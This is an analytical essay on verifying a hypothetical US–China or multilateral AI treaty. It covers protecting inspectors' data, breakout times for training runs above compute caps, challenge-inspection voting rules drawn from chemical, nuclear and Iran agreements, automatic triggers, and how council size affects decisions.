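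In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, which had relied heavily on staff lent by governments, with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The November draft, by contrast, would use American and Chinese inspectors and require everything to be shared with both governments. Its inspections would therefore be designed to pass data to national intelligence, which was an abuse of the system in Iraq.

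The comparison with Iraq applies less to China and the United States than to everyone else. Iraq was a defeated country facing a superpower that wanted to remove its government, and it had no inspectors of its own in the United States. China and the United States would inspect each other, so either could respond to an abuse by closing its own sites, while a smaller party to the November draft could only complain or leave.

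### Would it be the same for AI?

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks tests Coe and Vaynman's argument on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would have to declare training runs above a certain size to each other in advance and let a jointly governed secretariat monitor them, but the agreement would not cap training runs. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something did not match.

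Even this limited bargain would reveal sensitive information. To check whether a run was as large as its developer claimed, a monitor might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites supported the military, and how a leading laboratory organised its work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why missile silos are easier to verify than biotechnology. A silo has one purpose and satellites can see it, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, like a silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter.

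Narrow reports can also reveal more than they appear to. A series of totals from one laboratory would show how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, the totals might show when the next model was due. Better AI would help the monitor catch prohibited runs, but it would also help the monitor draw these inferences, including from records stored years before. The author concludes that progress on detection can make the confidentiality problem worse. Spies can already get some of this information, but an agreement would supply it regularly and in verified form.

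The paper proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The two countries would design the checks so that evidence of compliance was separate from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen. The inspected side could also verify what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The paper acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this against a hostile state.

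The article also describes a similar disagreement in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly end up covering civilian data centres but exempting the military ones that each side worried about most.

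AI differs from the nuclear case, where some agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. A government that believed a short lead in AI would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival of anything, however well inspectors kept its secrets.

### How to show inspectors less

The simplest precaution would be for inspectors to review sensitive code and data at the training site, under supervision, while the host logs what they open. Both drafts include supervised, logged access to data, the September one in *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The November draft also forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away, though it allows them to review material through a secure remote system instead of on site.

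These rules protect model weights much better than ideas, because an inspector could memorise an idea but not the weights. A new training method might fit into two sentences, while a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

The next step is to limit what the inspectors see. Under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a challenge inspection can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. Most of these measures would work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would not, because the inspectors need to check what the computers are running.

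Random selection would be especially useful. A site with 10,000 chips might have 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If a fifth of the servers were doing undeclared training, inspectors who examined 20 at random would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of them.

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

They would have seen less than 2% of the site. But if only one server in a hundred were involved, the chance would fall to 18%, so this method works better for large violations than small ones. It also assumes that an inspector can recognise undeclared training on a server.

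Cryptography could let the operator keep its logs without being able to rewrite them. Each day, the operator runs that day's log *L* and a random number *r* together through a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short string.

$$c = H(r \,\|\, L)$$

The inspectors take away only the string *c*, called a commitment, which reveals practically nothing about the log. If they later have questions about day 12, the operator shows them that day's log and random number in a secure room, and they recompute the string from these. If the operator has changed even one character of the log, the result will not match *c*.

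A commitment proves that nobody altered the log afterwards, but the log may have been false from the start. To check the log, the inspectors could pick a stretch of the run between two checkpoints and rerun it on a computer that both sides trust. If the declared code and data turn the first checkpoint into the second, that part of the log is probably genuine. Power meters could help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The trusted computer has to handle the actual weights, so it would need to stay on the site under joint guard.

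Ideally, the inspectors would receive only a yes or a no. Nuclear arms controllers developed equipment that gives such an answer in the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to let the agency confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without learning anything about the weapons' design. The full radiation measurements would have revealed classified details, so an information barrier, a shielded computer between the detectors and the inspectors, compared them with agreed thresholds for plutonium content, quality and mass, and showed only a pass or a fail. The work produced prototypes, but the three parties never brought a verification agreement into force.

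The hard part of building such a device is getting both sides to trust it. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors worry about a hidden switch that makes it always pass. One answer is to make several identical copies and let each side pick some at random to take apart. AI adds a further difficulty because an operator can rewrite its software to make a training run look like something else, whereas the radiation from plutonium follows from physics.

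Few of these tools are ready. On-site review, access logs and random selection need no new technology, and commitments are standard cryptography, but the trusted devices are much further from ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, describes six possible layers of verification. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and interviews with staff relatively simple, though they are unsure how well either would work against a determined state. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but they expect that violators could get around both these and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially. They say engineers still have to design, build or identify the trusted computers, suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, among other things. No one yet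 has a reliable way to detect code and data made to fool a check that repeats part of the run.

A cruder method may work sooner. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting a cluster's chips with slow network cables so that it can only run existing models. Inspectors could then check the cables without examining the software. This would protect almost every secret in the table except the location of the chips. The method would not help with a permitted training run, which needs fast cables, and it would fail if someone found a way to train well over slow ones.

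### Who is allowed to know

Someone has to decide who may receive the information inspectors collect, and the IAEA keeps that group small. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its statute forbids staff to disclose them. The agency may give specific information about a state to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as its duties require.

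Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention share more information. They routinely receive one another's declarations so that each can assure itself that the others comply. The final report of a challenge inspection, which assesses how much access the host allowed, goes to the executive council and every party. To offset this wider sharing, the convention has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW must ask only for the minimum information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and if a breach is serious, the director-general can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a party and the OPCW over leaks.

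These rules suit the typical secrets of a chemical plant, such as details of a process that a competitor would need a factory to exploit. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Punishing the inspector afterwards would not undo the theft, and the OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff. If an AI agreement adopted the same rule, the company would bear a loss that might run into billions of dollars. The five-year limit is less worrying, since most training methods would be out of date by then.

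The September draft starts out close to the IAEA's approach. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency shares nothing about a declared run unless it determines that the run violates the treaty. In that case, it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Article X adds a general duty to protect commercial, security and state secrets.

The governments on the council are parties too, and they need some information before they can make a finding, but the article on training does not say how much. Under *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, inspectors who check for banned research send the council compiled reports that keep as much sensitive material as possible confidential. A similar rule would make sense for training runs.

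The November draft explicitly forbids the technical body from filtering what it passes to the United States and China. Under the September rules, the Brazilian company with the medical model shows its code to an international agency, and no other government learns of the run unless something is wrong. Under the November rules, the American and Chinese governments learn of the run even if nothing is wrong, and most of the company's strongest competitors are based in those two countries.

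The November draft's own protections are hard to reconcile with its rule that the United States and China receive whatever the technical body receives. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but everything they pass to the technical body then goes to both countries. More seriously, the technical body can demand checkpoints of a monitored run, including the final model. Under the article on reviews, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but the sharing rule has no exception for checkpoints. Scher and colleagues do not say which article would prevail. If the sharing rule did, a Brazilian model, for example, would go to the United States and China even without its owner's agreement.

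Each power wants to reach its own verdict, which justifies giving it detailed evidence about the other. This is a much weaker reason to give both powers the same detail about everyone else, and the draft could limit them to summaries of other countries' runs unless a run looked suspicious. The draft does relax the rules for especially sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where foreign inspectors would have less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues recognise that countries may find such exceptions unfair.

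Both drafts also let the director-general release detailed information to parties or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The September version appears in *Article XIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Neither article requires the director-general to consult the information's owner first.

### One inspection at three levels of disclosure

The imagined data centre described at the start shows how much each group would need to know. Its government declared 5,000 chips and a 40-day run under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose inspectors enter on day 20, find 10,000 chips, and establish that all of them have been training one model since the first day.

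The inspectors see the most. They have read serial numbers, measured traffic between the two halves of the site and compared the logs with the commitments. They calculate that the run has already used 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the full amount declared for 40 days. At this rate, it will reach the cap in nine days.

Telling the council how much computation a training run has used so far would help it decide whether to act, but could also reveal a figure that companies keep secret. Council members who also know the number of chips (*N*), their peak speed (*p*) and the time elapsed (*t*) could work out what fraction of that peak the company achieves, which shows how good its engineering is.

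$$u = \frac{C}{N \times p \times t} = \frac{6.9 \times 10^{24}}{10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 1.73 \times 10^6} \approx 0.40$$

The inspectors could instead report only whether the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP by day 40 if it continues at this rate. Members could infer from a yes only that the company achieves more than 29% of peak. That answer reveals far less and is enough to justify an order to stop.

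A yes or no protects the company only if the council cannot keep asking. Five questions, each with a threshold chosen to halve the remaining range, would narrow the company's efficiency from anywhere between 0 and 100% to a band of about three percentage points. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance. The council would also need to know how the inspectors ruled out the innocent explanation, that the extra chips were serving customers. They could report that traffic between the two halves matched joint training, without including the recordings. A council member without AI experts of its own would have to take this largely on trust. (Under the November draft, the two council members would have the recordings as well.)

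The other parties need the least information while the council is deliberating, and might learn only that an inspection has taken place, or nothing at all. If the council finds a violation, it could publish the declared and actual numbers of chips, the dates, whether the run exceeded the cap, and the measures it has ordered. The code, checkpoints, serial numbers and network layout would stay with the inspectorate.

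This would probably satisfy most parties if the government concerned admitted the breach. If it claimed that the inspectors had made it up, the September draft's promise of enough information to judge would be much harder to keep. The traffic recordings and logs contain the evidence that the two halves were training together, but they also show how the company trains its models. The agency could let a few experts from countries that doubt the finding examine this evidence on the site, under the same rules as the inspectors. Sending copies to every government would settle the argument faster, but it would also reveal training methods that the cap depends on keeping scarce.

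## How fast must a suspected violation be answered, and who can order an inspection?

In the example above, inspectors entered on day 20 of a run that would have passed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29. The cap in the two published drafts is ten times lower, and the same 10,000 chips would have passed it before the end of day three. Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for the time a violator needs to complete a prohibited activity once it starts. If a council takes longer than this to get inspectors on site, it can only find out what happened, because it is too late to prevent the violation.

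### How long a prohibited run takes

Rearranging the earlier formula for the size of a run (*C*) gives the breakout time:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

Scher and colleagues put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that peak, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days. The table's second column uses these figures. The third assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, with chips running at 50% of that peak. Scher and colleagues call these faster settings realistic but optimistic.

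| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit at 50% | How easily others could find the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Probably very hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 70 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

These times assume that the chips are already wired together, the code and data are ready, nothing crashes, and doubling the number of chips doubles the speed. The last assumption makes the times too short for a violator with 100,000 chips, because large clusters lose more time moving data. The table counts chips in H100-equivalents, so it also applies to newer chips, but a violator would need fewer of them.

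The choice of *C* matters more than any of this. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the level at which they expect danger, and they estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips two weeks, so inspectors who arrived on day five would be too late to keep it under the cap but could still stop it before it produced such a model. Better algorithms would give them less time. If a new method cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third, the two weeks would shrink to about five days.

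A violator could also start from an existing model. Both drafts set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a finished model. At the slower settings, 10,000 chips would reach this cap in seven hours. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that either draft leaves unmonitored, would take six months.

The breakout time has to cover noticing the run, deciding to inspect, getting in and stopping it.

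$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{enter}} + t_{\text{stop}} < T$$

The monitors in the example took 12 days to notice anything. At the drafts' cap, that would leave 17 days for everything else if the run used 1,000 chips, but a run on 10,000 chips would have ended nine days before they noticed. Larger clusters finish sooner but are harder to hide, so the worst case for a council is probably a hidden cluster of one to several thousand chips, which might escape notice for a while and then finish within weeks. At a large declared site, any vote is likely to come too late, so the safeguards have to be in place before the run starts.

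Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting AI chips exist may make the breakout time too short. If the world scrapped its chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still allow chips because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep using existing AI. Their draft lets the council limit annual chip production so that no country can stockpile enough for a quick breakout.

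### Inspections that go ahead unless the council objects

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Arms controllers call this a red-light rule. Council members may stop an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

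*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, notes that the council has 41 members. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes. Eleven members can prevent the council from stopping it without voting for the inspection or even attending, and if the accuser and the accused both have seats, nine of the others are enough.

Most of the delay comes after the vote. Under the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The state then has up to 36 hours after they land to bring them to the edge of the site. The two sides may spend part of the following days arguing about where that edge is and, under managed access, what the inspectors may see. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their landing, so a team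 that lands 12 hours after the request may not enter until five days after the request. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours on the site, unless the state agrees to more.

A five-day delay is tolerable at a chemical plant, because it is hard to remove every trace of a nerve agent from pipes and drains in that time. It is also tolerable for a run on 1,000 chips, if somebody noticed the run early. On 10,000 chips, the run would finish two days before the inspectors got in.

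An AI treaty could keep the 12-hour vote and shorten the other steps. Inspectors could arrive quickly if the inspectorate kept a team on standby. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the OPCW can send a team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in under 24 hours because it has a standing division with its own staff and money. Keeping AI experts on standby would be harder. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 post from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

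### Inspections that need a vote in favour

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's green-light rule, an inspection happens only if the executive council approves it. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote yes within 96 hours of the request, and inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. An earlier draft required only a simple majority. The 30-vote threshold was a late concession to China, which wanted approval to be harder.

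The default matters more than the exact threshold. Suppose that 40% of a council's members want an inspection, 20% oppose it, and the other 40% stay silent to avoid offending anyone. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical rule and fail under the nuclear one. Such silence is likely to be common when the suspect is a major power and the evidence is a graph of electricity use.

Once an inspection is under way, the test-ban treaty switches to a red-light rule. The inspectors report their progress within 25 days of approval and carry on unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. This combination has some appeal for AI because states must agree before a first visit but cannot end it by doing nothing.

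Nobody has tried any of this in practice, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The timetable also reflects what the treaty bans. A nuclear explosion is over in a fraction of a second, so no inspector could arrive in time to prevent it. Inspectors would look for aftershocks and for radioactive gases that may seep out of the ground for weeks, and six days is fast enough for that. A training run lasts long enough for someone to interrupt it, so a quick decision is more valuable. It also leaves no radioactive gas for inspectors to detect afterwards.

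The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was slower still. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site and was not satisfied with Iran's explanation, it could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the matter. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by five of its eight votes, and Iran had three more days to do it. The United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union each had a vote, so together they could reach five without the other three members, Iran, Russia and China.

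Critics said that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That is true, but it helps inspectors less with work that involves no nuclear material, such as computer modelling of a warhead or an AI training run. In 24 days, 10,000 chips could complete eight training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Agreement | Who has to agree | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
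| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody, unless 31 of 41 council members object | 12 hours to object; access within 108 hours of the team's landing |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | 30 of 51 council members | 96 hours to decide; inspectors in the country within 6 days of the request |
| 2015 Iran deal | Iran, or 5 of the 8 members of the joint commission | 24 days from the request for access |
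| September AI draft | A majority of 15 council members | No clear limit on the decision; access 24 hours after it |
| November AI draft | The United States and China | No limit on the decision; access 24 hours after it |

### Approval under the two AI drafts

Both AI drafts name the chemical convention's challenge inspection as their model, but neither copies its red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Article X of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires approval by a majority of the fifteen-member council. Article X of the November draft requires consensus between the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or a friendly country. The notes to the two articles do not explain this reversal.

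The September wording leaves some doubt about how many votes an inspection needs. Article X refers to "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight of the fifteen members, but six could be enough under the general voting rule. A suspected state would insist on eight.

It is also unclear how long the council may take to decide. The September draft's 24-hour limit on seeking consensus refers to accepting or rejecting "the changes", so it may apply only to the technical rules. If it also covers inspections, the decision and the wait for access would take about 48 hours in total. A run that takes 70 hours on 10,000 chips would then leave 22 hours for noticing and stopping it. The November draft has no deadline, so a government that did not want to be seen refusing could delay the decision by continuing to study the evidence.

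Once the council has decided, both drafts require much faster access than the older treaties. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, others may watch it from outside and search people and vehicles that leave. Both drafts suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours.

Choosing inspectors could still cause delay, because the inspected party and the party that requested the visit must both approve the team. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent this delay if the lists were long enough and nobody could remove names at the last minute. A treaty should probably forbid changes to a list once a request has arrived.

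A party with a milder concern can first ask the other side for an explanation. The other side must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues say that even five days may be too long, and on 10,000 chips the run would end before the answer was due. But a party need not wait for the answer, because Article X lets it request an inspection directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves far more time for talk. A party that has asked its council to clear up a doubt can call for a special session of the full conference if the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent.

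Both drafts permit an attack on a data centre as a last resort, and they tie these deadlines to the risk that a frightened government will launch one. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling if it comes within hours or days. If the council is slow, a prohibited run might finish, or a rival might attack a site where nothing was wrong.

### Why no state has demanded a chemical inspection

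In almost thirty years, no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention. Yet the United States has accused Russia, Iran and others of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states put formal questions to Russia in October 2021. Russia answered with questions of its own, and none of the 45 requested an inspection.

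Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but other reasons probably matter as much. An accuser has to say where to look and what it expects to find, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. The accused state can limit what inspectors see, claim to have been cleared if they find nothing, and demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Many governments have preferred quieter methods, such as private talks or an OPCW investigation of an attack that has already happened.

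A defender of the system could argue that the right to request an inspection works as a deterrent, since a state that expects an inspection will not cheat. This can't be determined from the record, because the right would go unused whether it deterred every state or none. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the right would lose its credibility if no state exercised it. The red-light rule, which makes an inspection very hard to vote down, is also untested because no state has requested an inspection.

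How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. A government that believed a rival's training run could bring lasting dominance, or human extinction, would have a stronger reason to speak up than one that suspected a small stock of nerve gas. But it would have to decide within days whether to reveal how it knew, and its best source might be an informant inside the rival's leading laboratory.

Both drafts reduce the need for one party to accuse another. The council can consider an inspection on the basis of an analysis by the inspectorate's Information Consolidation division, which gathers the intelligence that parties send in. But the council's members must still vote, and in the November draft the United States would have to vote openly for an inspection in China, or China for one in the United States.

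An inspectorate can raise the alarm itself, as the IAEA did over North Korea. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples from the country suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the director-general requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board of Governors found it in non-compliance. No inspector entered the sites, but the request led to a formal finding in under two months. That is quick for diplomacy, but a training run on 1,000 chips would have finished within the first month.

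Another way to avoid accusations is to make short-notice visits routine. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe even closer monitoring under the INF Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, so nobody had to request a visit.

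The November draft adopts this approach for declared clusters, where parties must accept continuous verification that may include resident inspectors, cameras and power meters. Challenge inspections would then matter mainly for undeclared sites. Both drafts allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, more than New START's annual quota, which might help make them ordinary. But even routine access depends on the host's continued consent. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues record that Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later.

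### Letting the instruments call the inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, plus any measurements operators volunteer. If the data showed an anomaly in computing activity, an inspection would follow automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. Parties could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites.

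The proposal is based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. These inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The figures support a permanent inspectorate with sensors. They provide little evidence about automatic triggers, which the authors added based on a two-day research event. The proposal does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be.

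That is the hardest part of the design, because violations would be rare and innocent oddities common. Suppose the network checks *s* sites *k* times a year, and each check has a probability *f* of raising a false alarm. If there are *v* real violations a year and the network catches each with probability *d*, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{v\,d}{v\,d + s\,k\,f}$$

If 1,000 sites were checked weekly and one check in a hundred gave a false alarm, inspectors would face about 520 false alarms a year. If there were also one real violation, and the network had a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be genuine. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so a large agency could perhaps visit every site, but the OPCW has only around 100 inspectors. A country with 400 of the sites would receive about 200 unnecessary visits a year, ten times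 the limit in the two drafts.

Requiring two kinds of evidence would greatly reduce false alarms. If an alarm sounded only when both the electricity data and the network traffic looked wrong, and errors in the two were independent, false alarms would fall from 520 to about five a year. The chance of catching the real violation would drop from 90% to 81%, and about one alarm in seven would be genuine. In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, because a burst of customer demand could raise both readings at once.

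Nuclear monitoring has produced this kind of mistake even though its signals are far better understood. In August 1997 instruments picked up a small tremor in the Russian Arctic, and American officials told reporters that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. Seismologists then placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and the US government eventually withdrew the suspicion. An automatic trigger might have sent inspectors to Russia because of an earthquake, which would have been embarrassing but arguably less harmful than months of accusations.

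Violators would also adapt to the triggers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that energy data may reveal only large violations, and that a state could disguise a cluster's energy consumption or build the cluster inside a power plant. A violator could stay just below the thresholds if they were public, but keeping them secret would let an inspected state claim they had been chosen to catch it. Governments would then argue about who sets the thresholds instead of whether to inspect a particular country. This is probably an improvement, because they would have to settle the question before they knew whom it would hurt.

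A trigger could first require the operator to release more data within a few hours, such as the previous week's network traffic. If this did not explain the reading, inspectors would set out unless a large majority of the council stopped them. If the extra data resolved 95% of the 520 false alarms, the other 26 would lead to visits. The treaty should also treat a sudden loss of data as an alarm, because a violator could otherwise avoid detection by unplugging the sensor.

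### Acting before anyone votes

Inspectors do not have to prove a violation to stop a training run for a few days. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, so a paused run can resume with little lost except time. If renting an H100 costs two dollars an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle costs $480,000 a day. That is a lot of money to lose because of a faulty meter, but not much for a company that trains models on this scale, and the treaty could set up a fund to repay it.

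Both drafts let the inspectorate order such a pause without asking the council. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour in a model, the inspectorate can halt the run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges that continuing is safe. The council gets involved only afterwards, and in the November draft either government could veto the order. The developer therefore loses time while officials deliberate, which reverses the usual burden.

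Both drafts place the power to pause a run in their rules on declared runs and base it on what the model can do, so neither clearly allows a pause when a site is using twice as much electricity as it should. The power is also of little use against a secret run, since the inspectorate cannot halt a run it does not know about. A treaty could fix the first problem by also allowing a pause for unexplained readings, limited to perhaps 72 hours unless the inspectors found something.

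Other rules in the drafts apply without an order. A party that discovers a run above the cap on its territory must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the inspectorate's approval. Under the November draft, if the technical body concludes that its methods can no longer show what a cluster is doing, the cluster's chips must be switched off and stay off under supervision. An operator who blocked a sensor would then lose the use of the site, which is a better deterrent than the threat of a vote. The same draft mentions chips that the council could disable remotely. Scher and colleagues think secure devices for governing chips remotely would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months.

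In both drafts, the director-general can also immediately change the training caps, the size at which a cluster becomes subject to monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Approval requires a majority in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the agreement of both governments in the November draft.

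Suppose researchers publish a method that makes training three times as efficient. The director-general could cut the cap to a third of its level the same afternoon, and any training run in progress that was between the two caps would become illegal. Under the November rules, an ordinary change stands unless someone vetoes it, but an emergency change would lapse if no one acted within 30 days, and the old cap would return. The most urgent changes would therefore be the easiest to undo, perhaps because staff make them with the least consultation.

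A run on 1,000 chips takes about 30 days, so a violator with a cluster of that size could wait for the 30-day change to lapse and then start. Neither draft specifies whether the director-general could renew the change for another 30 days. The emergency power also doesn't include inspections, so the director-general can outlaw a run immediately but needs the council's approval to send a challenge team to check whether it has stopped.

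### What inspectors can establish after the run

Inspectors who arrive late can still look for the model, the records and the people who made it. For the usual design of language model, the computation used in training is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of pieces of text the model processed during training. Inspectors can read *P* from the model file. *D* has to come from the logs or the staff. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion pieces of text, would have used about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, right at the drafts' cap.

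Inspectors can check electricity bills, which the operator cannot easily alter because the power company keeps them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 40% of peak uses about 980 megawatt-hours, whether it takes 70 hours or a month. If the site used only 200 megawatt-hours in the whole period, the run almost certainly did not happen there. If it used 2,000, the run was possible, but the chips might have been serving customers instead.

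Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview staff, examine training records and review code at the developer's offices. They also expect that data centre inspections could detect past runs only if the chips themselves kept logs of their activity. The suspect would hold most other evidence, and under either draft would have 24 hours to remove or destroy it. The search of people and vehicles leaving the site would catch someone removing chips, but not someone sending files over a network. A two-terabyte model can be sent in 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

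For this reason, late inspection is less useful for AI than for most of the weapons in the older treaties. Chemical weapons inspectors could count what remained of a declared stockpile and watch it being destroyed, but AI inspectors could watch a model being deleted without knowing whether other copies existed. Scher and colleagues say that if a model is dangerous simply to run, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as what they train on them, which would require more invasive monitoring.

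An inspection can still limit the damage after a training run has finished. A developer will usually want to spend weeks on post-training and testing after a large run, and inspectors could stop that work. Copies of the model also need chips to run on, so if inspectors learn the model's size and design, they can tell monitors at other sites what to look for. The council can also remove the cluster that trained the model before a second, larger run begins.

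## How does the number of members affect what a council can do?

A larger council usually takes longer to agree, and its secrets are more likely to leak because more governments hold them. But it may judge evidence better, and states without a seat may accept its decisions more readily. These four effects grow at very different rates, and some depend more on the voting rule than on the number of members.

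The calculations below compare councils of 2 members (the November draft), 15 (the September draft) and 35 (the IAEA's Board of Governors) with a full conference of about 190. The probabilities are invented, so the results show how quickly an effect grows with size, but not how likely a real council is to leak or deadlock.

### Time to agree

Assume that a decision needs everyone's consent and that each member has a 5% chance of blocking it, whatever the others do. A council of *n* members then agrees with probability

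$$0.95^n$$

Delegates also wait for instructions from home. If a government takes 12 hours on average to send them, with some much faster and others much slower (an exponential distribution), the average wait in hours for the first *k* of *n* replies is

$$12 \times \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1}\right)$$

| Members | Pairs of members who might bargain | Chance that nobody blocks | Wait for every reply | Wait for a majority of replies |
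|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 15 | 105 | 46% | 40 hours | 9 hours |
| 35 | 595 | 17% | 50 hours | 8 hours |
| 190 | 17,955 | 0.006% | 70 hours | 8 hours |

Under consensus, a council must wait for instructions from the slowest government, so the wait grows with every new member. Under majority voting, the wait hardly changes with size, and a council of fifteen would get the instructions it needs faster than a council of two that needs both governments to reply. This assumes that every reply is a yes and that nobody wants a debate. If each member spoke for five minutes, fifteen members would need an hour and a quarter and 190 would need almost 16 hours. Even so, at the drafts' cap, where 10,000 chips finish a prohibited run in about 70 hours, requiring consensus could delay a council more than its size would.

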